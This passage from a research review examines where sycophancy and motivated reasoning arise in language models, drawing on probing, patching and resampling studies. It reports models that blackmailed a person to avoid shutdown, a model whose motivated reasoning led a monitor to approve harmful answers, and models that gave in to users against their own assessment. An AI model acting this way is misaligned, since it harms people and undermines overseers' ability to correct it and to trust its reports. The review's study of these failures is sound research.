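One comparison would settle how much of a bias comes from searching. Researchers first let agents gather their own evidence for users with opposite hopes:

free bias = P(A | hope for A, own search) − P(A | hope for B, own search)

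They then give the same model a fixed set of reports that is equally strong on both sides, and vary only the hope:

fixed bias = P(A | hope for A, fixed set) − P(A | hope for B, fixed set)

Suppose the bias is 50 percentage points when the model searches for its own evidence (the free bias) and 20 when the evidence is supplied (the fixed bias). The search then contributes the 30-point difference, and the other 20 points arise when the model assesses the reports or gives its answer. If the free and fixed biases were equal, the search would contribute nothing. The 30 points correspond to adding attention last in the eight-condition design, so they include any interaction between a biased search and a biased assessment.

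None of the experiments above made this comparison for a wish. Xiao and Yu supplied all the relevant evidence in one condition, but they varied the order of the documents, not the user's belief. When the models searched for themselves, ranking the document that supported a wrong answer first made nine of the ten clearly more likely to adopt that answer, by 8 to 66 percentage points. Too many responses were missing to judge the tenth. When the models received the full text of all five relevant documents, order had a detectable effect on only one of the ten, of 7.5 points.

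Searching alone may not explain the whole difference. The searching agents could take only three actions and saw only a nine-word extract of each document until they opened it, while the others had every document in full. GLM-5 also declined to choose an answer in about two-thirds of the runs with supplied evidence, which left little room for a bias to appear.

A fairer version would keep the amount and format of the evidence the same. The researcher would give the documents that one agent had opened, word for word, to new runs of the same model, some with one hope and some with the other. She would do this with the documents gathered under each hope and with the balanced set, shuffling the order each time. The balanced set also has to leave the question open. If it contained first-hand records that settled the question, every kind of bias might disappear, and the researcher would wrongly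 conclude that the search had caused all of it.

The scores that Xiao and colleagues gave to documents can be used to check whether a wish affects the search, without relying on the final answer. If agents working for a user who hopes for A read documents with a higher average score for A than those read by agents whose user hopes for B, the wish has changed the search, even if a later stage hides the effect.

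Biased search can't fully explain sycophancy, because models also adopt users' mistaken opinions on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where there is nothing to look up. If a wish affects which evidence the model uses there, it must do so inside the model.

### How an opinion reaches the answer

Chen and colleagues traced a user's opinion through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They compared three prompts on science questions with four options. In their example, the correct answer is helium, but the user prefers hydrogen.

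| Prompt | Label of helium | Label of hydrogen | User's opinion | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | D | B | None | D |
| Opinion | D | B | "I believe the answer is (B)" | B |
| Label-swapped | B | D | None | B |

The opinion and the swapped labels both change the answer from D to B, but only the opinion makes the answer wrong. Each prompt ended with the beginning of the model's reply, so the next token had to be an option's letter.

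They first used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at the final position into scores for the four letters at each layer, as if that layer were the last. Up to layer 16, the correct letter scored no better than chance. From layer 17, the model clearly favoured the correct letter in the plain run and the user's letter in the opinion run. Chen and colleagues call this step answer retrieval.

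The logit lens can miss information that the model has not yet turned into an answer, so Chen and colleagues also patched the state at the final position from the plain run into each of the other two runs. In the label-swapped run, patching had almost no effect before layer 17. In the opinion run, it began to restore the correct answer at about layer 12. By then, some information about the user's opinion had reached the final position, several layers before the model retrieved an answer. They call this earlier step opinion registration.

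Patching individual attention heads showed a similar division. Retrieval heads in the later layers mattered in both comparisons, while a set of earlier heads, the "opinion heads", mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Probes could decode the user's preferred option from the opinion heads but could not reliably decode the correct one.

Removing the opinion heads made the model much less sycophantic. Removing a single head raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when the user stated a wrong opinion, and no single removal lowered accuracy on the plain questions by more than 6 points. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the four strongest heads with those from the plain run, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 100% to 13.5%.

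Two other small models had the same order of events, with retrieval starting after layer 17 in Mistral-7B and after layer 27 in Gemma-2-9B. But the opinion was spread over more heads, and replacing ten of them left 18.6% of answers sycophantic in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma. The best single removal raised accuracy by only 16 to 18 points.

The opinion heads in Llama do more than copy a letter. Eight of the ten strongest were the same when the questions had no lettered options, and again when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it. The heads also seem to carry a pointer to the user's answer more than the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues moved an opinion head's output into an unrelated trivia question, it made the original wrong answer more likely, but only about a fifth as much as a retrieval head's output did. A pointer would have little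 effect there because the prompt it refers to was missing.

Many of these heads exist before a model is trained as an assistant. Seven of the ten strongest heads in the assistant version of Llama were also among the ten strongest in the version without that training. The assistant's ten had less than half as much effect in the earlier version, whereas the retrieval heads hardly changed. This suggests that the training made the model more responsive to opinions without altering how it retrieves answers, although choosing the heads that ended up strongest somewhat exaggerates the increase.

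A user can also apply pressure without suggesting an answer, by saying only that the model's answer seems wrong and asking "Are you sure?" In Llama, only four of the ten strongest early heads under this pressure were the same as when the user suggested an answer. Several of the others carried the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress it. Mistral also relied on a largely different set of heads, but Gemma changed its answer on too few questions to analyse. Two kinds of pressure that both produce sycophancy can therefore work through different parts of a model.

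### Registering an opinion is not selecting evidence

A stated opinion can bias a model's answer only if the model registers it, whichever stage the bias affects. The opinion heads' role in bringing the wish into the process therefore doesn't place the bias at the attention stage. A model that had correctly judged the answer to be helium and wrote "B" only to please the user would also need information about which option the user preferred. So would a model that had come to believe the answer was hydrogen. Removing the opinion heads reveals no more about the stage than deleting the user's sentence from the prompt would.

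Chen and colleagues included only questions that Llama answered correctly on its own and for which at least one wrong opinion changed its answer, about 33% of the questions it demonstrably knew. The other 67%, on which Llama kept its answer, might have helped here. On those questions, the opinion heads may have been less active, or they may have passed on the opinion just as strongly and later layers may have kept it from changing the answer. In the second case, the difference between a sycophantic answer and an honest one would arise after registration.

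The redirected retrieval looks more like selective use of evidence. The later heads draw information from the correct option in the plain run, but from the option the user named in the opinion run. Both options are in the prompt each time, and the opinion changes which one contributes to the answer.

Even so, an option is a possible answer, not evidence for one. The facts about helium and hydrogen come from the model's weights, and the experiment didn't measure which of them the model used. The model might have identified helium as correct before layer 17 and then fetched hydrogen's letter, which would be a bias in the readout. The opinion might also have made hydrogen seem better supported, which would be a bias in interpretation. Retrieval would look much the same in all these cases.

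A prompt that contains real evidence would make the difference easier to see. Suppose the model reads the reports on both companies, including the one about A's layoffs, before the user states a hope. Researchers could replace the model's internal states at the layoffs report with states from a version in which nobody lost their job, and measure the effect on later layers. If the replacement changed those layers when the user hoped for B but not when the user hoped for A, the hope would be preventing the model from using the report, and the bias would belong to the attention stage. If the replacement changed the later layers equally in both cases, but the layoffs counted for less when the user hoped for A, the model would be using the evidence but discounting it.

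## Does a wish change how the model weighs the evidence?

A model can read the layoffs report and use it, but still give it too little weight because the user hopes A will win. A researcher can test for this by giving every run the same reports and changing only the user's hope. The model says which company each report favours, and how strongly, before naming a winner. If it named the winner first, it might choose ratings to match.

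### Two sets of ratings

In Ditto and Lopez's enzyme experiment, people examined an unwelcome test result more critically than a harmless one. A model with the same double standard would rate a report as weaker when it counts against the user's hope than when it counts in favour. The ratings in this table are invented and run from 1 (very weak) to 7 (very strong).

| Report | Favours | Rating if user hopes for A | Rating if user hopes for B |
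|---|---|---|---|
| A has completed many similar contracts | A | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| B has lost a major client | A | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| A has laid off staff | B | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| B has made a cheaper bid | B | 4.3 | 5.1 |

If *S*(A) is the average rating of the reports that favour A, and *S*(B) the average of those that favour B, then

slant = [*S*(A) − *S*(B) if user hopes for A] − [*S*(A) − *S*(B) if user hopes for B]

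The first bracket is 5.45 − 3.65 = 1.8 and the second is 4.65 − 4.85 = −0.2, so the slant is 2 points. If the model merely rated every report a point higher when the user hoped for A, the increases would cancel and the slant would be zero.

Differential scrutiny can mean accepting good news too easily, judging bad news too harshly, or both. Replacing the user's stated hope with a neutral sentence would show which is happening. If the layoffs report scored 4.5 in these neutral runs, the drop to 3.0 when the news is unwelcome would reflect harsh treatment of bad news. In the enzyme experiment, the unwelcome result may also have been surprising. The layoffs experiment avoids that problem because the news is equally surprising whichever company the user prefers.

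However, a low rating could also reflect bias at the response stage, because the model might judge the layoffs report fairly but write a low number to please the user. The line-length experiment dealt with this problem by adding a second measure. Here the researcher could also ask how often companies win contracts soon after layoffs, since the user's hope gives the model less reason to distort that answer.

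### Political arguments and assigned personas

Pate, He and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. They gave ten models the materials from four published experiments on political opinion. Two of the experiments asked people to rate the arguments for and against a policy as well as their own support for it. In one of these two, from 2013, James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus had people read about oil drilling or an immigration bill. People rated the arguments for their own party's position as stronger only when the material described the parties as polarised.

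Pate and colleagues compared the models with the Democratic participants, because most models lean left. They calculated the gap between the ratings of the favourable and unfavourable arguments for each version of the materials, then measured how closely the models' gaps correlated with the human ones. The correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.23 to 0.52 for the 2013 experiment and from −0.08 to 0.18 for the other. They concluded that the models did not reproduce human motivated reasoning.

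That doesn't rule out a wish affecting a model's ratings. In the main experiment the models had no party, so a description of polarised parties gave them no clear reason to favour either side. A model could also have a strong slant of its own that didn't match the human pattern. The researchers also gave some models demographic personas and again found no human-like pattern, but they did this in an experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes that asked only about support, not about the strength of arguments. Because of refusals, only three of the ten models could be compared in all four experiments.

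In the same data, the models' ratings of the arguments were less closely related to their verdicts on the policies than people's were. Among people, average support for a policy correlated with the average ratings of the arguments at 0.79 and 0.90 in the two experiments. For the models, the correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.77. A wish could therefore slant a model's ratings without changing its verdict much, or change its verdict without affecting the ratings.

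Saloni Dash and colleagues, by contrast, reported in 2025 that models showed human-like motivated reasoning when assigned traits such as political affiliation and gender. Pate and colleagues suggest that any motivation a model shows may depend heavily on its persona.

But a persona can change a model's performance without giving it a preferred conclusion. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), models playing a physically disabled person scored 33% lower on reasoning tests, on average, than models playing an able-bodied person, because they made false assumptions about the persona. A researcher who compared one persona with no persona might mistake such a decline for resistance to unwelcome evidence. Comparing two opposed personas, such as the sales directors of A and B, would be safer, provided both perform equally well in neutral cases.

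### One résumé under different names

The closest thing to differential scrutiny in a model comes from a hiring task in which Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They kept the résumé the same but varied the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman. A name that changes the decision counts as a wish in the sense used here, because it favours one conclusion independently of the evidence.

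They used eight prompts on which the model's decision varied, and generated 500 chains of thought for each résumé and name. They grouped similar sentences, then estimated each group's effect by restarting the model just before and just after a sentence from that group and comparing how often it decided to interview the candidate. Sentences describing the candidate's earlier job as more senior were among those that made rejection more likely. The model could count a long career against a candidate as overqualification, and even speaking two languages could lower the chance of an interview.

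When the résumé had a Black woman's name rather than a white man's, the model wrote somewhat more sentences that favoured an interview and fewer that opposed one, though the correlation was modest (*r* = 0.25). In a separate statistical analysis, the kinds of sentence the model wrote accounted for an average of 77.5% of the names' effect, but the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

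This fits a bias in interpretation, since the model drew different considerations from the same document. It could also be a bias in selection, if the name changed which lines of the résumé the model took up. The 77.5% comes from a regression, which can't establish the direction of the effect. A model that already leaned towards rejection would also write more reasons for rejection. Having the model rate every line under every name would show whether it valued the same experience differently.

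### Playing down a principle

A wish can also come from training. Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to pursue an aim and then gave it written principles that opposed that aim. In one setting, training rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, it rewarded the model for recommending the safe option, the risky option, an immediate gain or a larger delayed one.

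In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training question, and training reinforced the highest-scoring response over the lowest. The researchers then tested it on about 60 new questions per setting, with the opposing principles added to the prompt. They asked the model to say which response it thought was right, work through the principles one at a time, and then answer.

As training went on, the model broke the principles more often in all five settings. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), based on signs such as logical jumps and vague statements, and these scores also rose. One of the researchers scored 50 responses from one setting by hand, matching Gemini's score exactly on 27 and to within a point on 46.

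The examples resemble differential scrutiny. A model trained to prefer immediate gains had to apply a principle about long-term value. It played the principle down, arguing that it might not need the larger reward in a year, and stretched a principle about being helpful to support taking the money now. A model trained to comply with harmful requests defended writing a racist essay by arguing that the essay would make people angry and so lead to social change. Such reasoning sometimes led a small monitoring model to approve answers that it rejected when shown the answers alone.

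The prompt may have encouraged this, because a model that has just stated its preferred answer may then defend it. When Howe and Carroll instead told the model simply to follow the principles, it complied more often. In most settings compliance still fell during training, but less smoothly. They ran each experiment once, on one model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The judge could see the principles, so it may have marked reasoning as motivated partly because the conclusion broke them.

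The comparison doesn't quite isolate the wish either. The safe and risky copies are mirror images, as the definition of a wish requires, but each received principles opposed to its training, so the copies differed in both the wish and the text they read. Researchers could fix this by giving both copies the same principles and the same choice, then asking how strongly each principle supports the safe option. That test would still concern rules more than evidence, because a model can bend an instruction without necessarily misjudging a fact.

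### Answers that form before the reasoning

Ratings and chains of thought show how a model weighs evidence only if the written weighing helps produce the verdict. A model that had chosen A before writing its ratings could rate the layoffs report low to justify that choice. The error would then be in the readout, or in an assessment the model made while reading the prompt.

Some models seem to have an answer before they start reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. A probe on the residual stream just before the reasoning began could usually predict the final answer, with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. The exception was logical deduction, where the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88 and reasoning improved the models' accuracy most.

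To test whether this early signal affected the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the model by adding the probe's "yes" or "no" direction to its internal states while it wrote. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than adding a random direction of the same size. In one case the model accepted a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi after writing that he is a basketball player. In others it stated correct facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

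The invented fact about Messi might reflect a bias at the interpretation stage, where a lean towards one answer distorts the premises. Stating the correct facts and then drawing the wrong conclusion looks more like a failure at the response stage. However, the researchers also steered the model while it wrote the final answer, so they may have pushed it towards "yes" directly.

Models can often reach the same answer without their written reasoning, but misleading reasoning can still change it. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots. But on a task about spotting anachronisms, more than half of every model's answers changed when they substituted reasoning that contained a mistake.

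Those models had no special training in reasoning, and steering had little effect on the one reasoning model the researchers tried. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a software tool. Before the first word of reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9. At the strongest setting, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction.

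The reasoning often changed to fit the flip. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. Under steering, it concluded that the request called for setting the volume to 100.

### Agreement that builds up

Neither of those experiments varied a wish. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) did put pressure on the model, and reached the opposite conclusion about timing. A user shared doubts or a personal story with each of four small reasoning models, then asked a science question and suggested a wrong answer. Each model had usually answered the question correctly without this pressure.

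Duszenko looked for the sentences that committed a model to the user's answer. For each sentence, the model continued 20 times from just before it and 20 times from just after it:

importance = share correct from before the sentence − share correct from after it

A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 is a sycophantic anchor. In one example, the user described a tsunami that destroyed a grandmother's village, and suggested that plate boundaries cause tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it cited the tsunami as a reason to lean towards the user's suggestion, which it favoured from then on.

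Probes at the end of the prompt scored 55% to 68% across the four models, on a balanced accuracy measure where guessing gets 50%. Probes at the end of the anchor sentence scored 73% to 78%. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during reasoning and that the prompt doesn't determine it. If so, the error could arise from how the model handles the question as it writes.

The evidence for that is mixed. A score of 68% is well above chance, so for some models the prompt already contained part of the signal. The probes also classified sentences rather than final answers. All the sentences in a response share one prompt, so a probe at the end of the prompt can't distinguish an anchor from an ordinary sentence in the same response, even if the prompt already determines the outcome. Including such pairs in a comparison would make the early score too low.

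In the main model, only about 140 of the 509 responses contained a strong anchor, yet there were 1,462 sycophantic anchors in total, or about ten for each of those responses. Accuracy can't fall by half that many times in one response unless it recovers in between, so many of these sentences may not have been lasting commitments.

### Why the probes disagree

*Why2Speak* (2026) reports another late decision, in a model that can act or abstain. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, probes predicted the decision no better than the text alone did, but at the end they predicted it almost perfectly.

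| Study | What the probe predicted | Before or during reasoning | At the end, or at the anchor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Yes or no | 0.69 to 1.00 | – | AUC |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Whether the model calls a tool | Above 0.90 at the start | Close to 1 | AUC |
| *Why2Speak* | The model's decision | 0.64 to 0.68 midway | 0.976 | AUC |
| Duszenko | The kind of sentence | 55% to 68% at the start | 73% to 78% | Balanced accuracy |

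The scores in the last row aren't on the same scale as the others, and the tasks differ even more. A model can often judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible as soon as it reads the sentence, but a chain of logical deductions takes more work. Cox and colleagues' results support this explanation, since early prediction was weakest on the task where reasoning helped most. Predicting an answer is also different from predicting whether pressure will change it. Mirtaheri and Belkin tried to predict whether a model would follow a hint before it had done any reasoning, and they did clearly better than guessing but made many errors.

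A probe may also detect the word a model is about to write rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave two small models puzzles with several candidate answers and probed their states just before they named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the upcoming candidate 97% of the time. A probe for the final answer at the same position was right 22% of the time, not clearly better than the 19% expected from guessing. The probe still could not detect the final answer sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in the conclusion, but one token before, it was right 86% of the time.

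This casts some doubt on the late rises. The probes for sycophantic anchors improved fastest over the last five tokens of the sentence, when the model may have been writing the user's answer. The doubt is smaller for probes placed before the reasoning, because the next words are usually the start of an explanation. It also doesn't apply everywhere, since Han and colleagues could read the final answer more easily than the next candidate when they tested Qwen3-8B on academic questions, using a different kind of probe and with the model's reasoning mode on.

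For the contract case, the timing has to be measured on that task, because a model might settle on A immediately when one company is plainly better, but only after much reasoning when the reports conflict.

### What reasoning corrects and what it hides

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that asking models for written reasoning usually changes how often they give in to users, which it wouldn't do if the reasoning only justified an answer already chosen. They tested six models, all from 2025 or earlier, with a wrong answer suggested either by the user or by a Stanford professor. The table shows how often a model adopted the wrong answer, first when answering directly and then with reasoning, as a percentage of the questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion.

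| Model | User's suggestion | Professor's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% → 17% | 16% → 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% → 14% | 50% → 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% → 24% | 77% → 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% → 25% | 51% → 18% |
| o3-mini | 5% → 1% | 22% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% → 8% | 84% → 21% |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the models and increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the shift towards the professor's view may be reasonable deference. Models gave in more often on questions without a correct answer, such as everyday moral dilemmas, where an argument can support either side.

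Feng and colleagues tracked how strongly the internal states of three open models favoured the suggested answer. The states already leaned somewhat towards that answer at the first token of the response. Asking a model to reason weakened this lean before it had written anything, so part of the benefit came from the instruction and not from the arguments that followed. During the reasoning, the lean grew in some responses and reversed in others.

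They interpret this as evidence that reasoning does more than carry out a decision made at the start. But they grouped the responses by whether the model gave in when it answered directly and whether it gave in when it reasoned. The group that gave in only when reasoning would be expected to start near one answer and must finish at the other, so the reversals in the averages are partly a result of the grouping.

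When models did give in to the suggestion, this was often not apparent from their reasoning. On questions with a correct answer, the most common pattern was that the reasoning supported a different answer, or none, but the model still concluded with the suggested one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer. On questions of opinion, it mostly gave the advantages of the suggested option and left out its drawbacks.

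These patterns suggest bias at different stages. An invented fact or a convenient miscalculation suggests biased interpretation. A one-sided argument could come from selection or interpretation, because the model may have either overlooked the drawbacks or considered and dismissed them. A conclusion that contradicts the preceding argument suggests that the bias entered when the model answered. However, this sorting is based only on the text, and a model could produce any of the three patterns after settling on its answer early.

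### Testing whether a stated reason matters

Resampling tests a model's written reasons directly, by removing one and letting the model continue. Macar and colleagues applied it to scenarios in which four reasoning models learned that they faced shutdown and blackmailed the person responsible. The models sometimes wrote that their survival took precedence over other ethical considerations. Removing these sentences hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, and they were the easiest kind to remove without the model writing them again. The researchers suggest that these statements are closer to rationalisations than to causes.

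Other written reasoning clearly does affect the verdict, as the same researchers showed by transplanting reasoning into runs that had never seen the hint. Those runs had not already settled on a verdict, so the text must have influenced them. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and regard it as real reasoning, but biased by the hint's effect on many small choices about which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to reconsider. They chose questions on which they already knew the hint worked, so their evidence doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

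In the contract case, suppose the model writes "the layoffs are probably seasonal" far more often when the user hopes for A than when the user hopes for B. The researcher can resample the reasoning until it no longer includes that idea, then count how often the model still predicts A. If it predicts A less often, discounting the layoffs was part of how the user's hope changed the prediction. If it predicts A just as often, and no other excuse has replaced the one removed, the remark about seasonal layoffs only justified a prediction the model would have made anyway.

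## Does the model answer against its own assessment?

A forecaster who wants A to win may judge the odds to be even and still predict A. Her wish affects only which winner she names, not how she reads the evidence. A language model makes the same kind of error if the user's hope changes its answer without changing its assessment of the evidence.

A researcher can see the model's answer but has to infer its assessment. She can try to hold the assessment fixed while changing the conditions under which the model answers, or look for the assessment in the model's internal states and compare it with what the model writes.

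### Changing the reader, the costs or the question

If a model rates B as more likely to win but names A to please the user, it should name A less often when someone other than the user will read the forecast. Shapira and colleagues found no such drop when the reader was an independent grader, though a model may have learned to agree with the user regardless of who reads its answer.

The researcher can also change what each mistake costs. Suppose the model puts A's chance at *p*, a wrong forecast of A costs the user *x*, and a wrong forecast of B costs *y*. Naming A has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*x* and naming B one of *py*, so the model should name A only if

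*p* > *x* / (*x* + *y*)

If wrong forecasts of A and B are equally bad, the cut-off for naming A is 50%, and a model that thinks the odds are even can name either company. If a wrong forecast of A is three times as bad, the cut-off rises to 75% and the same model should name B. A user's hope for A would then no longer affect the answer if it only settles ties. If the model still named A for users who hope for A, the researcher could keep raising *x* to find the point at which it switches to B. But a model that believed A had an 80% chance would also name A at three to one, so the researcher has to supply the probability, as in the answering run of the eight-condition design, or ask the model for it separately.

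Changing the format of the answer can separate a model's predictions from its likelihood judgments. Park and colleagues used this method with people and found more bias in their predictions than in their likelihood judgments. Suppose a model predicts A 25 percentage points more often when the user hopes for A than when the user hopes for B, but says A is the more likely outcome only 5 points more often. The other 20 points probably arise at the response stage. The 5 points could come from any stage, since a model can also adjust a likelihood judgment to please the user.

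A stated probability is also an imperfect record of the assessment. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model for a diagnosis. If the probability summed up everything the model had gathered about the patient, adding its diagnosis should not improve predictions of who was ill. But it cut the prediction error by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for the weaker Llama 4 Scout.

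Nobody in that experiment hoped for a particular diagnosis, so a mismatch between a model's probability and its decision is not by itself a sign of bias. To indicate bias, the mismatch has to change depending on which answer someone hopes for.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, infers a model's assessment from its answers to neutral questions. It counts a later statement made under pressure as a lie only if those answers were consistent. But the pressure may have changed the assessment as well as the statement, and asking again afterwards doesn't settle whether it did. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this objection to an experiment in which a model answered questions about a secret word. When researchers later asked for the word, the reply may have shown only what the model favoured by then, not a choice it had made at the start.

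### What models represent and what they answer

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared internal states with answers in six open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each model came in two versions, a base version trained only to continue text and a post-trained version trained further to be an assistant.

The first task was to say whether a German text was the work of a person or an AI. There were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Each AI text had a human counterpart on the same topic. Laubrock measured how strongly a model leaned towards calling a text AI-written:

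lean = log *P*("AI") − log *P*("human")

Probes on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, with a median *d′* of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did as well or better, so separating the texts did not require a deep understanding of authorship. But the models used little of this information in their answers. They used less of it after post-training than before in 14 of 18 comparisons, and *d′* fell by 0.34 on average.

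The second task was to judge negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Post-training usually helped here. The table gives the *d′* of the answers before and after post-training.

| Model | Authorship of textbook summaries | Truth of negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 → −0.04 | −0.88 → 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.01 → −0.49 | 0.06 → 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.64 → 0.68 | 1.97 → 4.54 |
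| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 → −0.44 | 0.80 → 3.10 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.01 → 0.39 | 4.54 → 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.55 → −0.02 | 4.54 → 4.54 |

In every base model, including those whose answers were close to or below chance, probes reached 4.54, the highest possible score for the negated statements. The Gemma base models seldom replied "True" or "False", so their scores are less reliable. The post-trained OLMo 3's score for authorship is also less reliable.

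### Why a shifted criterion can't explain a score below zero

Laubrock calculated *d′* from the lean, not from the one-word answers:

*d′* = √2 × z(AUC)

The AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher lean than a randomly chosen human text. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that such a measure doesn't depend on the judge's threshold because it covers every level of confidence that could serve as a cut-off.

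After post-training, Gemma 3 12B scored −0.81 on the chat messages, which corresponds to an AUC of about 28%. In pairs of one message by a person and one by an AI, it leaned further towards "AI" for the person's message 72% of the time.

A reluctance to call anything AI-written could not produce that result, because it shifts the scores of all the texts by the same amount. Suppose the model's lean toward "AI-written" is 0.2 for an AI text and 0.9 for a human text, so it calls both AI-written. If reluctance subtracts 2 from each, the model calls both human, but the human text still scores higher. This kind of criterion shift can reduce a good judge's accuracy to chance, but it can't reverse the order of the texts.

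The models did have strong criteria as well. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same one-word answer to more than 95% of the texts. Laubrock also told the models that 20% or 80% of the texts were by AI, which for an ideal judge should move the lean by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.77

The base models moved by 6% to 51% of that amount. Five of the six post-trained models moved too far, by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount, although part of the increase arises because their probabilities are generally more extreme. One sentence in a prompt can therefore shift a model's criterion substantially, even when it gives no information about the text.

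A model can give reversed answers that match its own assessment if it has a mistaken idea of how AI writes. In the three-stage account, that is an error of interpretation. Probes trained on the newspaper segments also sorted the chats the wrong way round, because features that marked AI writing in the newspaper segments marked human writing in the chats. In their answers about the chats, the models mostly treated long words, nouns and hard-to-read prose as signs of AI, but the AI messages in these chats were less formal than the human ones.

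### What stitching and patching located

To find out where post-training had changed the answers, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version of a model, base or fine-tuned, with the upper layers of the other, a method called stitching. The upper layers didn't decide the result, which suggests that post-training had affected more than the last step before the answer. An Apertus model with 8 base layers at the bottom and 24 fine-tuned layers above them judged the textbook summaries at least as well as the base model (0.59 against 0.43). With 8 fine-tuned layers at the bottom and base layers above, the score fell to −0.50, which is worse than either original model. Stitching therefore has effects of its own, and its results are better evidence of which weights can carry the change than of where the model computes it.

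Activation patching located the change within the prompt. At layer 16 of 32, swapping the states at the text's positions between the two versions of each model, Apertus and OLMo 2, had no effect. Swapping the states at the positions after the text, which hold the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference between the versions. In the lower half of the network, the text's states also carried part of the difference in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2.

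For the negated statements, the positions after the statement carried the whole repair from about the middle of the network onwards. In earlier layers, the models differed. In OLMo 2, putting the fine-tuned model's states for the statement itself into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair. The base model's upper layers used these states correctly, so training had improved how OLMo 2 encoded a negated sentence. In the other three models that Laubrock traced, the same exchange transferred at most 19% to 45% of the repair, depending on the model.

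Laubrock's term "readout" covers everything between the representation of the text and the answer, so it includes more than the response stage. At the positions after the text, the model collects information from the text and combines it before answering, so selecting and weighing can both happen there.

Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of who wrote news articles. The score rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chats. Probes could identify who wrote the chats about as well as before. The model's answers now followed the signs of AI authorship in news, even where those signs indicated the wrong author.

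Laubrock's study shows that a model's answers can fail to use information the model contains, and that training can set the direction of this failure. It did not test the effect of a wish, because nothing in it favoured one answer over the other. A researcher could use its method to do so by having a teacher tell the model that she hopes her pupil wrote an essay, or that she hopes an AI did, and comparing probes and answers under both hopes. If the hope lowered the model's lean by the same amount for every essay, only the criterion would have moved. If it changed how the essays ranked, the model would be treating their features differently.

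### Does the assessment survive pressure?

*Not Just RLHF* (2026) applied probes to Llama-3.1-8B while other speakers pressed it towards a wrong answer. On questions with four options, probes trained without this pressure picked the correct answer 18.75% of the time when the pressure came from named peers and 1.5% when it came from other assistants, compared with 25% for guessing. The paper concludes that the wrong answer had replaced the correct one inside the model rather than merely blurring it.

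If so, the assessment moved along with the answer. But the researchers took these readings at the final layer, where a probe may only detect the letter the model is about to write, as Han and colleagues found in their puzzles. Patching shows the timing better. Restoring an unpressured state at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, while restoring one at layer 18 or later recovered 96.8% of the lost probability of the correct answer. The pressure had taken effect by the middle of the network. This is equally consistent with a changed assessment and an early decision to conform.

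*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) supports the opposite view. In three models of up to 8 billion parameters, the attention heads that mattered most for sycophancy overlapped with those that mattered most for lying, and heads' importance for the two correlated at 0.49 to 0.93. The paper argues that if a lying model knows the truth, so does a sycophantic one. To measure importance in both cases, the researchers took a run that gave a wrong answer and replaced a head's output with its output from a run that gave the correct one. The shared heads are weak evidence for the paper's argument because a head could matter for both sycophancy and lying by helping to produce any answer. Chen and colleagues ruled out this possibility in their own experiment by swapping the option labels.

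### Reluctance to act

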